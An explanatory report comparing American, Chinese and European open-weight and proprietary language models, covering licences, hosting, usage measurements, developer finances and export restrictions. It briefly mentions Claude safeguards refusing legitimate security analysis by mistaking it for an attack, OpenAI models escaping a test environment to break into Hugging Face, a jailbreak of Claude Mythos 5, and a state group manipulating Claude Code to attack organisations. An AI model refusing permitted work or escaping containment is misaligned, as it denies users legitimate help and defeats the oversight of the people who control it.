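# Open-weight and proprietary language models: how the work is dividing between American, Chinese and European providers

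## Open weights, proprietary models and hosting explained

A large language model is a computer program that writes text or code by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its abilities depend on its weights, a very long list of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the predictions are good. The code that uses these numbers to produce answers is short by comparison, and much of it is standard, so anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model.

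A proprietary model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, so other people can normally use it only through a service that the developer or one of its partners runs. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever conditions the developer attaches. The weights are ordinary files. In *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, at 1.56 terabytes, less than many external hard drives hold.

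### Three ways to use a model

A bank might want a model to summarise loan applications, which contain clients' names, incomes and debts. It could send each application to a model developer's API, an interface that lets the bank's software use a model on the developer's servers. It could instead use an inference host, a company that runs models, often other developers' open-weight ones, and sells the output. Or it could install a model on its own servers. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, and providers usually charge for it by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word.

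| | Developer's API | Inference host | The bank's own servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the loan files? | The developer | The host | The bank alone |
| Who can cut off access? | The developer, or a government with power over it | The host, but the bank can take an open-weight model to another host | Nobody outside, if the bank holds the weights for good |
| Who can modify the model? | The developer; the bank only with tools the developer sells | The host; the bank as far as the host allows | The bank |
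| Who pays for the chips? | The developer, which recovers the cost in its price per token | The host, which does the same | The bank, whether the chips are busy or idle |

A developer may have its own reasons to keep what customers send. The American company Anthropic requires customer data from its model Claude Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days so that it can study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. It admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs" with customers. A bank that uses a host has to trust the host instead of the developer. The model's nationality then matters less for privacy than one might expect. If a Dutch host runs a Chinese open-weight model on Dutch servers, the loan files go to the Dutch company, and the Chinese developer need never receive them.

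The same statement by Anthropic shows how quickly customers can lose access to a proprietary model. On the afternoon of 12 June 2026, the US government ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers, although its other models kept running. Fable 5 came back 19 days later, on 1 July, after the government had lifted the order, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

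A bank in that position could have changed supplier if it had been using an open-weight model on a host. Seven hosts were selling Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Willison wrote about its release, most of them at Moonshot's own price. But hosts do add conditions. Databricks, an American data company, forbids customers to use the output of the Kimi models it hosts to build competing AI systems. Moonshot's licence for the downloadable K3 weights has no such clause.

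Whoever controls a model's weights can also control which tasks it will do. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open-weight models, was investigating a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried Claude models, whose safeguards blocked much of the work because they misclassified analysing an attack as launching one. The staff then finished the job with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A bank's security team could run into the same obstacle. But criminals can use open-weight models too, and can retrain them to remove their safeguards.

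*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight Nvidia A100 chips, enough to run an open-weight model of 70 billion weights, at roughly $15,000 a month. At a hypothetical host price of $1 per million tokens for the same model, that sum would buy 15 billion tokens. If the bank used fewer tokens than that each month, its own server would cost more than the host, even before the cost of staff to maintain it. The largest models need far more hardware. In *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, the analyst firm RedMonk judged Kimi K3 impractical to run locally because of its size.

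Some banks mix these arrangements. BNP Paribas describes a "multi-model approach" in which the choice depends on performance, data sensitivity and geography. HSBC runs commercial models from the French company Mistral on its own internal systems under a multi-year contract. So a company can keep its data in-house without using an open-weight model. Unlike someone who has downloaded a freely licensed model, though, it still depends on the supplier, because the contract sets what it may do with the model and for how long.

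### Open weights and open source

People often call open-weight models "open source". In software, the term means that anyone may read, change and redistribute a program's source code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition, asks for the same four freedoms in AI as in software: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. In its view, weights alone are not enough for this. A developer must also release the code that prepared the data and trained the model, along with all the training data it can legally share and a detailed description of the rest.

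With the weights, the bank can run the model, test it and train it further on its own examples. It cannot rebuild the model from scratch. If a regulator asks whether the training data could have taught the model to treat some groups of borrowers unfairly, the bank cannot determine from the weights what that data was.

The Open Source Initiative lets developers withhold some training data. Critics object that nobody can independently replicate a model without all its data, so the word "open" is an overstatement. The Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* defends the exception with cases such as medical AI, where privacy law forbids sharing patient records, and argues that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. The dispute affects few of the models that companies choose between. The models that passed the Initiative's trial of its definition were mostly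 research models, such as OLMo from the American institute AI2, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed.

In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) proposed a set of labels to replace the single word "open". The two most open tiers, "Open Source AI with Open Data" and "Open Source AI", both require the developer to publish the training code, but only the first requires all the data. "Open Weights AI" means the weights, and the code needed to run them, under an open source licence. "Weights Available AI" means the same files under a licence that restricts their use. The analyst firm RedMonk sorted 40 downloadable models in *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights* and put half under "Open Weights", half under "Weights Available", and none under either open source label. People usually call both halves open-weight, and this looser meaning is the useful one for asking who can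 obtain and run a model.

### Permissive and custom licences

A model's licence determines who may build a business on it. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both originally written for software, are permissive, which means anyone may use, change and sell the work for any purpose, provided they keep the legal notices attached. Custom licences add limits, mostly on large companies or particular uses.

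Moonshot AI has tightened its licence terms. For Kimi K2, in July 2025, it used the MIT licence with one added condition, that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue display the model's name. For K3, it kept that rule and added a stricter one. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months, must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before making any commercial use of K3. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud company that resells models is already above it.

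Almost none of this would apply to our bank. The K3 licence exempts internal use, so the bank could summarise loan files for its own staff without paying Moonshot or asking permission, however large its revenue. The exemption would not cover an app for customers. The bank would still need no separate agreement for one, because an app with a built-in assistant does not count as selling access to the model. But a big enough app would have to show the name "Kimi K3".

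A company's name or country is a poor guide to the licence terms of its models. RedMonk notes that Alibaba released a 27-billion-weight version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model under Apache 2.0, but a 2.4-trillion-weight version under a licence with commercial restrictions.

It is uncertain how far such restrictions hold. Courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights, and if it does not, licences that rest on copyright lose their legal basis. Licences are also hard to enforce once the weights have been released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military users had worked with Meta's Llama models although Meta's licence prohibited it, and concludes that what people can technically do with weights matters more than what the licence allows. That is persuasive for armies and criminals, but less so for a bank or a cloud company, which has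 a legal department and assets that a court can reach. Moonshot's rule for hosts is aimed at such companies.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because every copy in use ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. A developer cannot switch off a model that people have downloaded. Hugging Face can delete the model's download page, which stops casual users, but determined users can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A government can forbid companies to use the model, and law-abiding companies will stop, but the files remain. A developer that changes its mind can only publish its next model on stricter terms or keep it closed.

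The permanence protects customers, since neither the developer nor its government can remove the model from the bank's data centre. But it also makes faults harder to fix. The developer of a proprietary model can correct a weakness for every customer at once, while the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people install it.

### Training costs and costs per token

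A developer pays for training before it sells anything. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) puts the cost at about $4.6 million for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and more than $100 million for its successor, GPT-4, and the safety report gives hundreds of millions for leading models. This cost is the same however many people use the model. But the cost of inference grows with use, because each token requires another round of calculation with the weights, on chips that someone has to buy or rent, and then power.

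If training costs F, the model produces N tokens over its life, and each token costs c to produce, then the average cost of a token is F/N + c. If F is $300 million, training adds $3 to the cost of every million tokens when the model produces 100 trillion tokens, and 30 cents when it produces ten times as many. A developer with a proprietary model therefore wants as many users as it can get at a price above c. A host that downloads an open-weight model has no F to recover, so it can charge little more than c and still make money, and the developer that paid for the training has to compete with it. This is the reason for Moonshot's clause about hosts, and for a remark by Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, quoted by RedMonk: "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away."

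Developers that give models away usually expect to earn the money back elsewhere. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run its open-weight models, and Alibaba wants customers for its cloud business. Others sell hosting or adapt models for individual customers. Chinese developers can also draw on state funds.

A developer can hold F down through distillation, which means putting many questions to a stronger model and training its own model on the answers. Companies routinely distil their own large models into small ones, but many forbid competitors to distil those models, and American developers accuse Chinese ones of doing so anyway.

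### The division by region

The simplest account of the industry matches each of these choices to a region. On this account, American companies sell proprietary access to frontier models, the most capable publicly available at a given time. Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. European companies specialise in hosting models on servers in Europe and in efficient inference, which means getting more tokens out of each chip.

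RedMonk's overview supports the American and Chinese parts of this pattern, finding that the best American models are all closed and that the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 are, with rare exceptions, Chinese. The European part is harder to judge from the outside because it may depend as much on customers as on providers. BNP Paribas, for example, presents its contract with Mistral partly as a decision to work with a European technology partner on selected tasks. The reasons for the pattern are also unclear. Chinese developers might publish weights because they lack the chips to serve users worldwide themselves, because giving models away wins users from richer rivals, or because their government favours it. Each explanation implies a different future if chips become easier to get or the subsidies end.

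The obvious exceptions are American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Thinking Machines' Inkling; the Qwen models that Alibaba has sometimes kept closed; and Mistral, which trains its own models as well as offering computing power.

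## What the measurements show by region

Nobody has a full count of how much people use each model. Companies that sell proprietary models publish few usage figures, and developers that release weights cannot see what happens on other people's machines. Researchers instead use public evidence such as downloads, modified versions, marketplace traffic, test scores and mentions in scientific papers. Chinese developers now lead among open-weight models on nearly all of these measures, though the margin varies greatly with the method. Few of the measures include proprietary models, and in those that do, proprietary models still receive most of the money.

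### Downloads, derivatives and tokens

Most regional comparisons start with data from Hugging Face. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 language models published there since ChatGPT came out. It excludes image generators and other models that do not write text, and assigns each model to China, the United States or Europe by the headquarters of the organisation that released it.

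The download figures include every request for a model's files, whether by a person or a program. The derivative figures cover models that someone has made by training a published model further, for instance on legal documents. The uploader normally names the parent model on the download page, and a derivative with more than five downloads is counted in the parent's region. The figures for actual use come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which provided monthly token totals for its ten most used open-weight models.

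On this evidence, the lead passed from Europe to the United States and then to China, and each region had more than half of downloads and derivatives while it led. Europe's lead came entirely from Mistral's early models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. The United States took the lead with Llama 3, which Meta released in a range of sizes starting in April 2024. China then took it with DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3, and passed the United States in total downloads at the end of July 2025.

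| Total downloads of tracked models | March 2025 | March 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9 times |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1 times |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5 times |

China's share of new derivative models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026, while Europe's fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4%. On OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by open-weight models rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026.

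The best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Chinese open-weight models overtook American ones in downloads more than half a year later. Lambert and Brand argue that people who choose open-weight models tend to take the best one available, so a small lead in quality can become a large lead in use.

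China's lead in downloads also comes largely from one company's models. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads, and all the other Chinese developers together have about 208 million, far fewer than the Americans. The OpenRouter figures do not depend on one company in this way, since DeepSeek and the phone maker Xiaomi had the largest shares there in January 2026, at 31% and 27%.

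Interconnects, the newsletter that produced the report, has since moved the series to a dashboard that updates daily (*Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*). The report also includes lists, dated 23 May 2026, of the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size classes. The total downloads of those seventy models by region are as follows.

| Size, in billions of weights | China | United States | Europe |
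|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 186 million | 100 million | 13 million |
| 1–5 | 681 million | 163 million | none in the top ten |
| 7–9 | 292 million | 268 million | 90 million |
| 10–50 | 136 million | 119 million | 21 million |
| 50–100 | 39 million | 48 million | none in the top ten |
| 100–250 | 20 million | 38 million | 21 million |
| Over 250 | 95 million | 25 million | none in the top ten |

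Well over half of the Chinese total comes from models with fewer than 5 billion weights, small enough to run on a laptop. American models led between 50 and 250 billion weights because of Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Chinese models led again above 250 billion, mainly because of DeepSeek.

Other counts show the same direction, but almost all the numbers differ. Hugging Face reported in August 2026 that Qwen models had been downloaded about 2.045 billion times so far that year, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Alibaba's figure is more than 3 billion because it includes other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. The period it covers is unclear, since Fortune (2026) gives it as the total for the previous six months and CCPIT as the total to date. Alibaba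 also puts the number of Qwen derivatives above 300,000, about twice the 151,448 in Hugging Face's report, which Constellation Research quotes.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki, Lund et al., 2025) covers everything on Hugging Face, not just language models. The Decoder reproduces its ranking of countries by 2025 downloads, which counts only models in their first year. China has 44.2% of these downloads and the United States 27.9%. Britain, Germany, Switzerland, France and Spain together have about 6%, including 0.5% for France. The first-year limit excludes downloads of older Mistral models, which still raise Europe's total in *The ATOM Report*.

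### What the download figures miss

Software teams often run automated tests that fetch a small model again each time a programmer changes the code, and each fetch counts as a download. Lambert and Brand accept that this inflates the figures, especially for small models. The figures can also understate use, because a cloud company can download a model once, store it and serve it to thousands of customers.

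Both errors make small models look more important than they are. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads in *The ATOM Report*. Among all Hugging Face models that state their size, theCUBE Research attributes 83% of all-time downloads to those with under 1 billion weights and about 1% to those with over 100 billion. So the open-weight models that compete with Claude or GPT barely affect the totals. Lambert and Brand partly correct for this with a metric that compares a model only with others of similar size and age. Some American models do far better on this metric than on raw downloads.

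The series also has a technical weakness, because its method changed partway through. Up to 10 July 2025, Hugging Face supplied the figures for six leading developers, and Lambert and Brand filtered out abnormal daily spikes. After that, they collected totals themselves for every developer, without the filter. China overtook the United States within weeks of this change. The change probably did not create the shift, since token figures from a different company show it at about the same time, but it could have affected the size of the gap.

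Headquarters are a rough guide to where a model comes from. *The ATOM Report* lists AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which is headquartered in New York, under Europe. It also counts DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B as Chinese, although DeepSeek made that model by further training Meta's Llama. Many models cannot be assigned to a country. Hugging Face (2026) attributes about half of all downloads on its platform to models from individuals or groups without a clear base.

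None of these figures show where the users are. According to a discussion at Interconnects, Hugging Face does not publish downloads by the downloader's region. A Chinese share of 56% could mean that Chinese models have spread across the world, or that Chinese programmers download a great deal.

Lambert and Brand answer that every source of usage data they found shows the same trend as downloads. That is good evidence that China leads, but weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the size of its lead, because the small models that automatic systems fetch most often are disproportionately Qwen's.

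### How many months behind

Downloads are a poor measure of how good the models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the quality gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. For each major open-weight model, the lag is the number of days between the first date a publicly available proprietary model scored at least as high on the Progress Index and the date the open-weight model's weights became public. The testing firm Artificial Analysis designed the index for comparing models over time.

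Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten K3.1 Pro. The best proprietary model on that date, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag therefore grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model, and then drops. If nobody beat K3.1 Pro until 4 February 2027, the lag would reach 156 days and would have averaged 110 days since the release. A lag estimated on release days will always be shorter than one averaged over the year.

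Raschka's other examples show no steady narrowing. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December 2026. Its score of 323 leaves it about three months behind the Chinese leader. Earlier in the year, Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* suggested that the United States might regain the lead in open-weight model intelligence during 2026, but it had not done so by early December.

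Other estimates differ because they test different things. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models trailed by about three months on average, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, has put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. A model can match an older rival's average on a general index and still be weaker at one skill. Hacking tasks often need long chains of correct steps, where small differences in reliability add up. The institute's range is therefore a better guide than Raschka's 64 days for a government worried about cyberattacks.

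All these methods measure the distance to models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, all these figures understate how far open-weight developers are behind the best existing models.

### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers are one of the few sources that show the user's country. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched the full text of 21 million articles for the names of language models. Because "Llama" can mean the animal and a real model may appear only in a review of earlier work, Dunivin trained one classifier to check that the text referred to the model and another to check that the authors had used it. A third removed statements that only disclosed help with writing or similar chores. That left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

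Dunivin separates papers that use a single family of models, such as GPT or Qwen, from papers that use several. The single-family papers are better evidence of preference, because authors who compare many models have reason to include all the well-known ones.

In these single-family papers, GPT's share fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2% in the first half of 2026. Open-weight families reached 44.0%, and Qwen accounted for half of that. Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use. Llama's share fell from 12.0% in 2025 to 8.6% in 2026, and Mistral's was 0.8%.

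The 60.5% means something different when papers are separated by their authors' institutions. After adjusting for research field and date, Dunivin estimates that a 2026 paper with a Chinese institution behind it had a 37.1% probability of using a Chinese open-weight model. For papers with no visible link to China, the probability was 9.2% for Chinese open-weight models and 18.5% for open-weight models from elsewhere. Scientists outside China had taken up Chinese models quickly, from almost nothing in 2023, but they still used other open-weight models twice as often, and proprietary models most often.

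Dunivin could find an author's country for 82% of the papers that used a proprietary family but only 66% of those that used an open-weight one, so the estimate is more likely to miss the open-weight papers, which matter most here. Publication also takes months, so few papers from early 2026 can have used models released that year. Still, the study gives evidence of where models are used, which download counts don't show, and it suggests that a good part of China's lead comes from use within China.

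### Adding proprietary models

OpenRouter sells access to both kinds of model, so its records allow a direct comparison. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.13 quadrillion tokens from December 2025 to November 2026. Open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Proprietary models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending. On those shares, a token from a proprietary model cost customers roughly ten times as much on average as one from an open-weight model.

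凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix, reports the same study's regional results. Seven of the ten most used open-weight developers are Chinese, and together they had 83% of open-weight tokens over the year and 87% in the last eight weeks. If they kept that share in late November, they handled about two-thirds of all tokens on OpenRouter, including those from proprietary models. Chinese open-weight models received at most a little over a quarter of spending, which was the share for all open-weight models combined.

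Weekly rankings on the platform make China's lead look larger than these shares do. In the week to 22 November, six Chinese models among the top nine handled 111 trillion tokens and three American ones handled 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). That ratio of almost six to one leaves out the models below the top nine, which handled about 80 trillion of the platform's 210 trillion tokens that week. Depending on who made those models, the American share of the total could have been anything from 9% to 47%.

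Token counts are an awkward measure of work now that software agents use most tokens. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step. OpenRouter found that the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, against about 3,500 for requests from people. In November, agents accounted for 79% of tokens but only 21% of requests and 54% of spending. The provider has already stored much of this text, and customers pay nearly eight times as much for an ordinary input token as for a stored one. A cheap model can therefore top a token ranking by processing the same files repeatedly, without doing much of the work that customers value most.

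Spending on particular tasks supports this. *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (陈, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% of the week's spending on programming, the largest category by money, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1%. Kimi's second place also suggests that Chinese developers compete for expensive work as well as bulk traffic.

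OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to switch easily between models. According to Yicai Global, its figures leave out model developers' own APIs, cloud platforms, companies' own servers and consumer apps. These omissions probably understate the proprietary share overall, because a company that has settled on Claude or GPT has little reason to buy it through a marketplace. Leaving out companies' own servers has the opposite effect, since many of them run open-weight models. Lambert's newsletter expresses doubt that OpenRouter is useful for measuring closed models. OpenRouter's spending figures are still the best public evidence of how money divides between the two kinds of model, and the true proprietary share is more likely above three-quarters than below it.

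In June 2026, open-weight models handled nearly a third of AI requests on Vercel, an American service for building websites and apps, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. This share is not directly comparable with OpenRouter's 78% of tokens, because an agent's long request counts the same as a person's short question in Vercel's figure.

Spending on a country's models can also differ from the income its developers receive. When an American host serves DeepSeek's weights, the payment counts as spending on a Chinese model, although DeepSeek may receive none of it.

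## Anthropic and OpenAI: frontier models sold as a service

Customers pay the developer or a cloud partner it has chosen for access to Claude or GPT. Independent hosts cannot undercut these sellers because they do not have the weights. The value of this protection became easier to estimate in October 2026, when Anthropic filed an S-1, the prospectus a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has not published one, so its figures come mostly from press reports.

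### What customers' payments cover

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about twelve times that of a year earlier, according to the amended filing cited in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Its compute and infrastructure costs grew much more slowly. They were $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 4.3 times the total for the same months of 2025, according to the research firm Sacra.

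| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | loss of $1.7 billion |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | profit of $1.0 billion |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | loss of $0.6 billion |

The first-quarter compute and operating figures are Anthropic's totals minus the later quarters. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company earned less than 70 cents per dollar spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025.

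Sacra warns that this ratio is not a profit margin on sales, because the compute bill includes more than the cost of answering customers. But if all compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter, answering customers cost at most that much. If Anthropic published Claude's weights, a host paying the same for its chips could therefore charge about 40% less and still cover its compute. Anthropic uses that difference to pay for research, staff and the training of the next model.

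Anthropic attributes its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It has since tried to secure cheaper capacity. Its commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, now total about $895.4 billion, or 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Tully found that seven contracts worth $630 billion require Anthropic to pay 70% of that amount whether or not it uses the capacity. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to support the commitments, and that the company could struggle if demand for its coding products is close to saturation.

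With fixed costs this high, giving a leading model away would be very hard to justify to shareholders. Keeping it closed doesn't protect its price, though. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. OpenAI has cut prices more sharply. Shao and Graylin (2026) point out in the opinion article *Has the AI race shifted* that even after OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost 60% less per task, while scoring one point lower on a general index.

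OpenAI depends more on consumers. On 2 December 2026 it announced that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying users. Subscribers normally pay a flat monthly fee, so OpenAI earns most from light users and bears the cost of heavy ones. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that this figure, partly a projection from recent usage, had been flat for two months and was about 20% below target. The operating loss in the latest quarter was $13.5 billion.

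Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), a Chinese business article, puts OpenAI's expected cash use for the year at $45 billion, 80% above its January forecast. It also puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at 1.7 times OpenAI's, which implies that OpenAI's was about $10 billion. If so, OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue.

The same article suggests that a premium can be short-lived. GPT-6, released in September, accounted for 23.9% of API spending soon after its launch. GPT-6.2 came out in November to poor reviews from early testers and accounted for 5.9% at the same stage. Customers pay extra for the model they think is best and can leave within weeks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, who compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole Foods" and said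 cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. A developer that sells only premium models therefore depends on there being enough problems that cheaper models can't solve.

### Secrets and supervision

A rival that obtained Claude's weights would see the model's design and could train the model further and query it without limit, but it would not get the training data or training code. Anthropic describes its weights as a prime target for state-sponsored espionage in its S-1, according to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026).

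The weights are also a research tool. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to use each generation of models to help build the next, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if this fails. If a company with that plan published the weights of its best model, competitors could use the model to do their own research.

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can also watch for misuse. In September 2025 Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-supported group had manipulated Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, and that a few of the attempts had succeeded. Anthropic could see the traffic and act on it. If the group had been running an open-weight model on its own machines, the victims might have noticed something, but the developer would have had no records to examine.

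Supervision is still imperfect. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.2 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It has a financial reason not to look for them too closely. Anthropic acknowledges this conflict and has warned investors that tighter enforcement could slow its growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026).

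### The safety case and the price of safety

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its *Form S-1* (2026) gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The company argues that a rival who copies its models can reproduce their abilities without their safety controls. OpenAI has made a related point about its open-weight model, gpt-oss, saying that attackers could retrain it and OpenAI could not withdraw it.

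In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos, from general sale as well as keeping its weights private. The model could find hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser and combine several into a working attack. Anthropic gave access only to a small number of organisations, under the name Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair their software first.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, calls this a perimeter that did not hold. The main evidence in its *Model Panic* is that two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results within weeks by running several older open-weight models in parallel on the same software. That is a real objection to the idea that one company can contain an ability. It is weaker evidence that Glasswing achieved nothing, because the two firms already knew the software contained serious flaws of this kind,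 and defenders had gained some weeks to repair them.

Shao and Graylin argue that the companies keep their models closed because open models threaten a business that charges "a huge premium" for intelligence. They also argue that the companies' emphasis has shifted conveniently, since Anthropic used to complain about stolen intellectual property and now talks mainly about safety. Anthropic had not signed an open letter in support of open models, which Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was promoting in the summer. The timing is suggestive, but a company can have both commercial and safety motives, and it would behave in much the same way under either.

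The motives for keeping models closed are easier to tell apart when they favor different decisions. Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos, which a concern for prices alone would not explain. Once an open-weight model matches a closed one in dangerous skills, criminals can use the open-weight model, so keeping the closed one private prevents little additional harm. The measured lag of open-weight models is about seven months at most, so the safety argument is strong for a new model but fades within a year. Trade secrets and prices therefore better explain why Anthropic also keeps its old Claude models closed.

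### Who cannot buy access

Both companies restrict sales to Chinese customers. OpenAI began blocking API traffic from China in July 2024. Anthropic already barred customers in countries it doesn't serve, such as China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those countries. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese group therefore cannot buy Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services.

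The companies set these rules themselves, but the order that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone came from the American government. The Commerce Department issued it on 12 June 2026, only days after the two models launched, using export control powers that can treat giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered citizens of allied countries and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

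A document from Amazon reportedly triggered the order. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), Amazon told the administration about a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5, and the White House became worried about Chinese access. Amazon is also one of the three cloud companies through which nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows, and it competes with Anthropic for users (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Anthropic attributed the order to a "misunderstanding". The department lifted it on 30 June.

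R Street argues that the episode helped China. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the order, and its founder lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models" on X. R Street reasons that a developer in Nairobi or São Paulo will not commit to a technology that Washington can switch off. That reasoning is sound for anyone choosing a long-term supplier, but R Street does not count the customers who left, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the following quarter. The more lasting effect may be on contracts. Anthropic now warns investors that similar restrictions could return, last longer or cover more models. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality.

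### How much distillation explains

Chinese developers can still reach American models through resellers and false accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused three of them of doing so on an industrial scale. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The questions focused on the skills that set Claude apart, such as programming and using software tools.

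Anthropic responded by running programs that look for suspicious patterns in API traffic, tightening checks on the kinds of account the distillers had abused, and sharing information with other AI companies. It also began changing its service to make its answers less useful as training data. None of these measures can stop all copying, because a company that sends Claude thousands of programming tasks to train a rival model looks much like one that simply has software to write. Anthropic told investors in October that third parties were still trying to copy its models and had got round its access controls.

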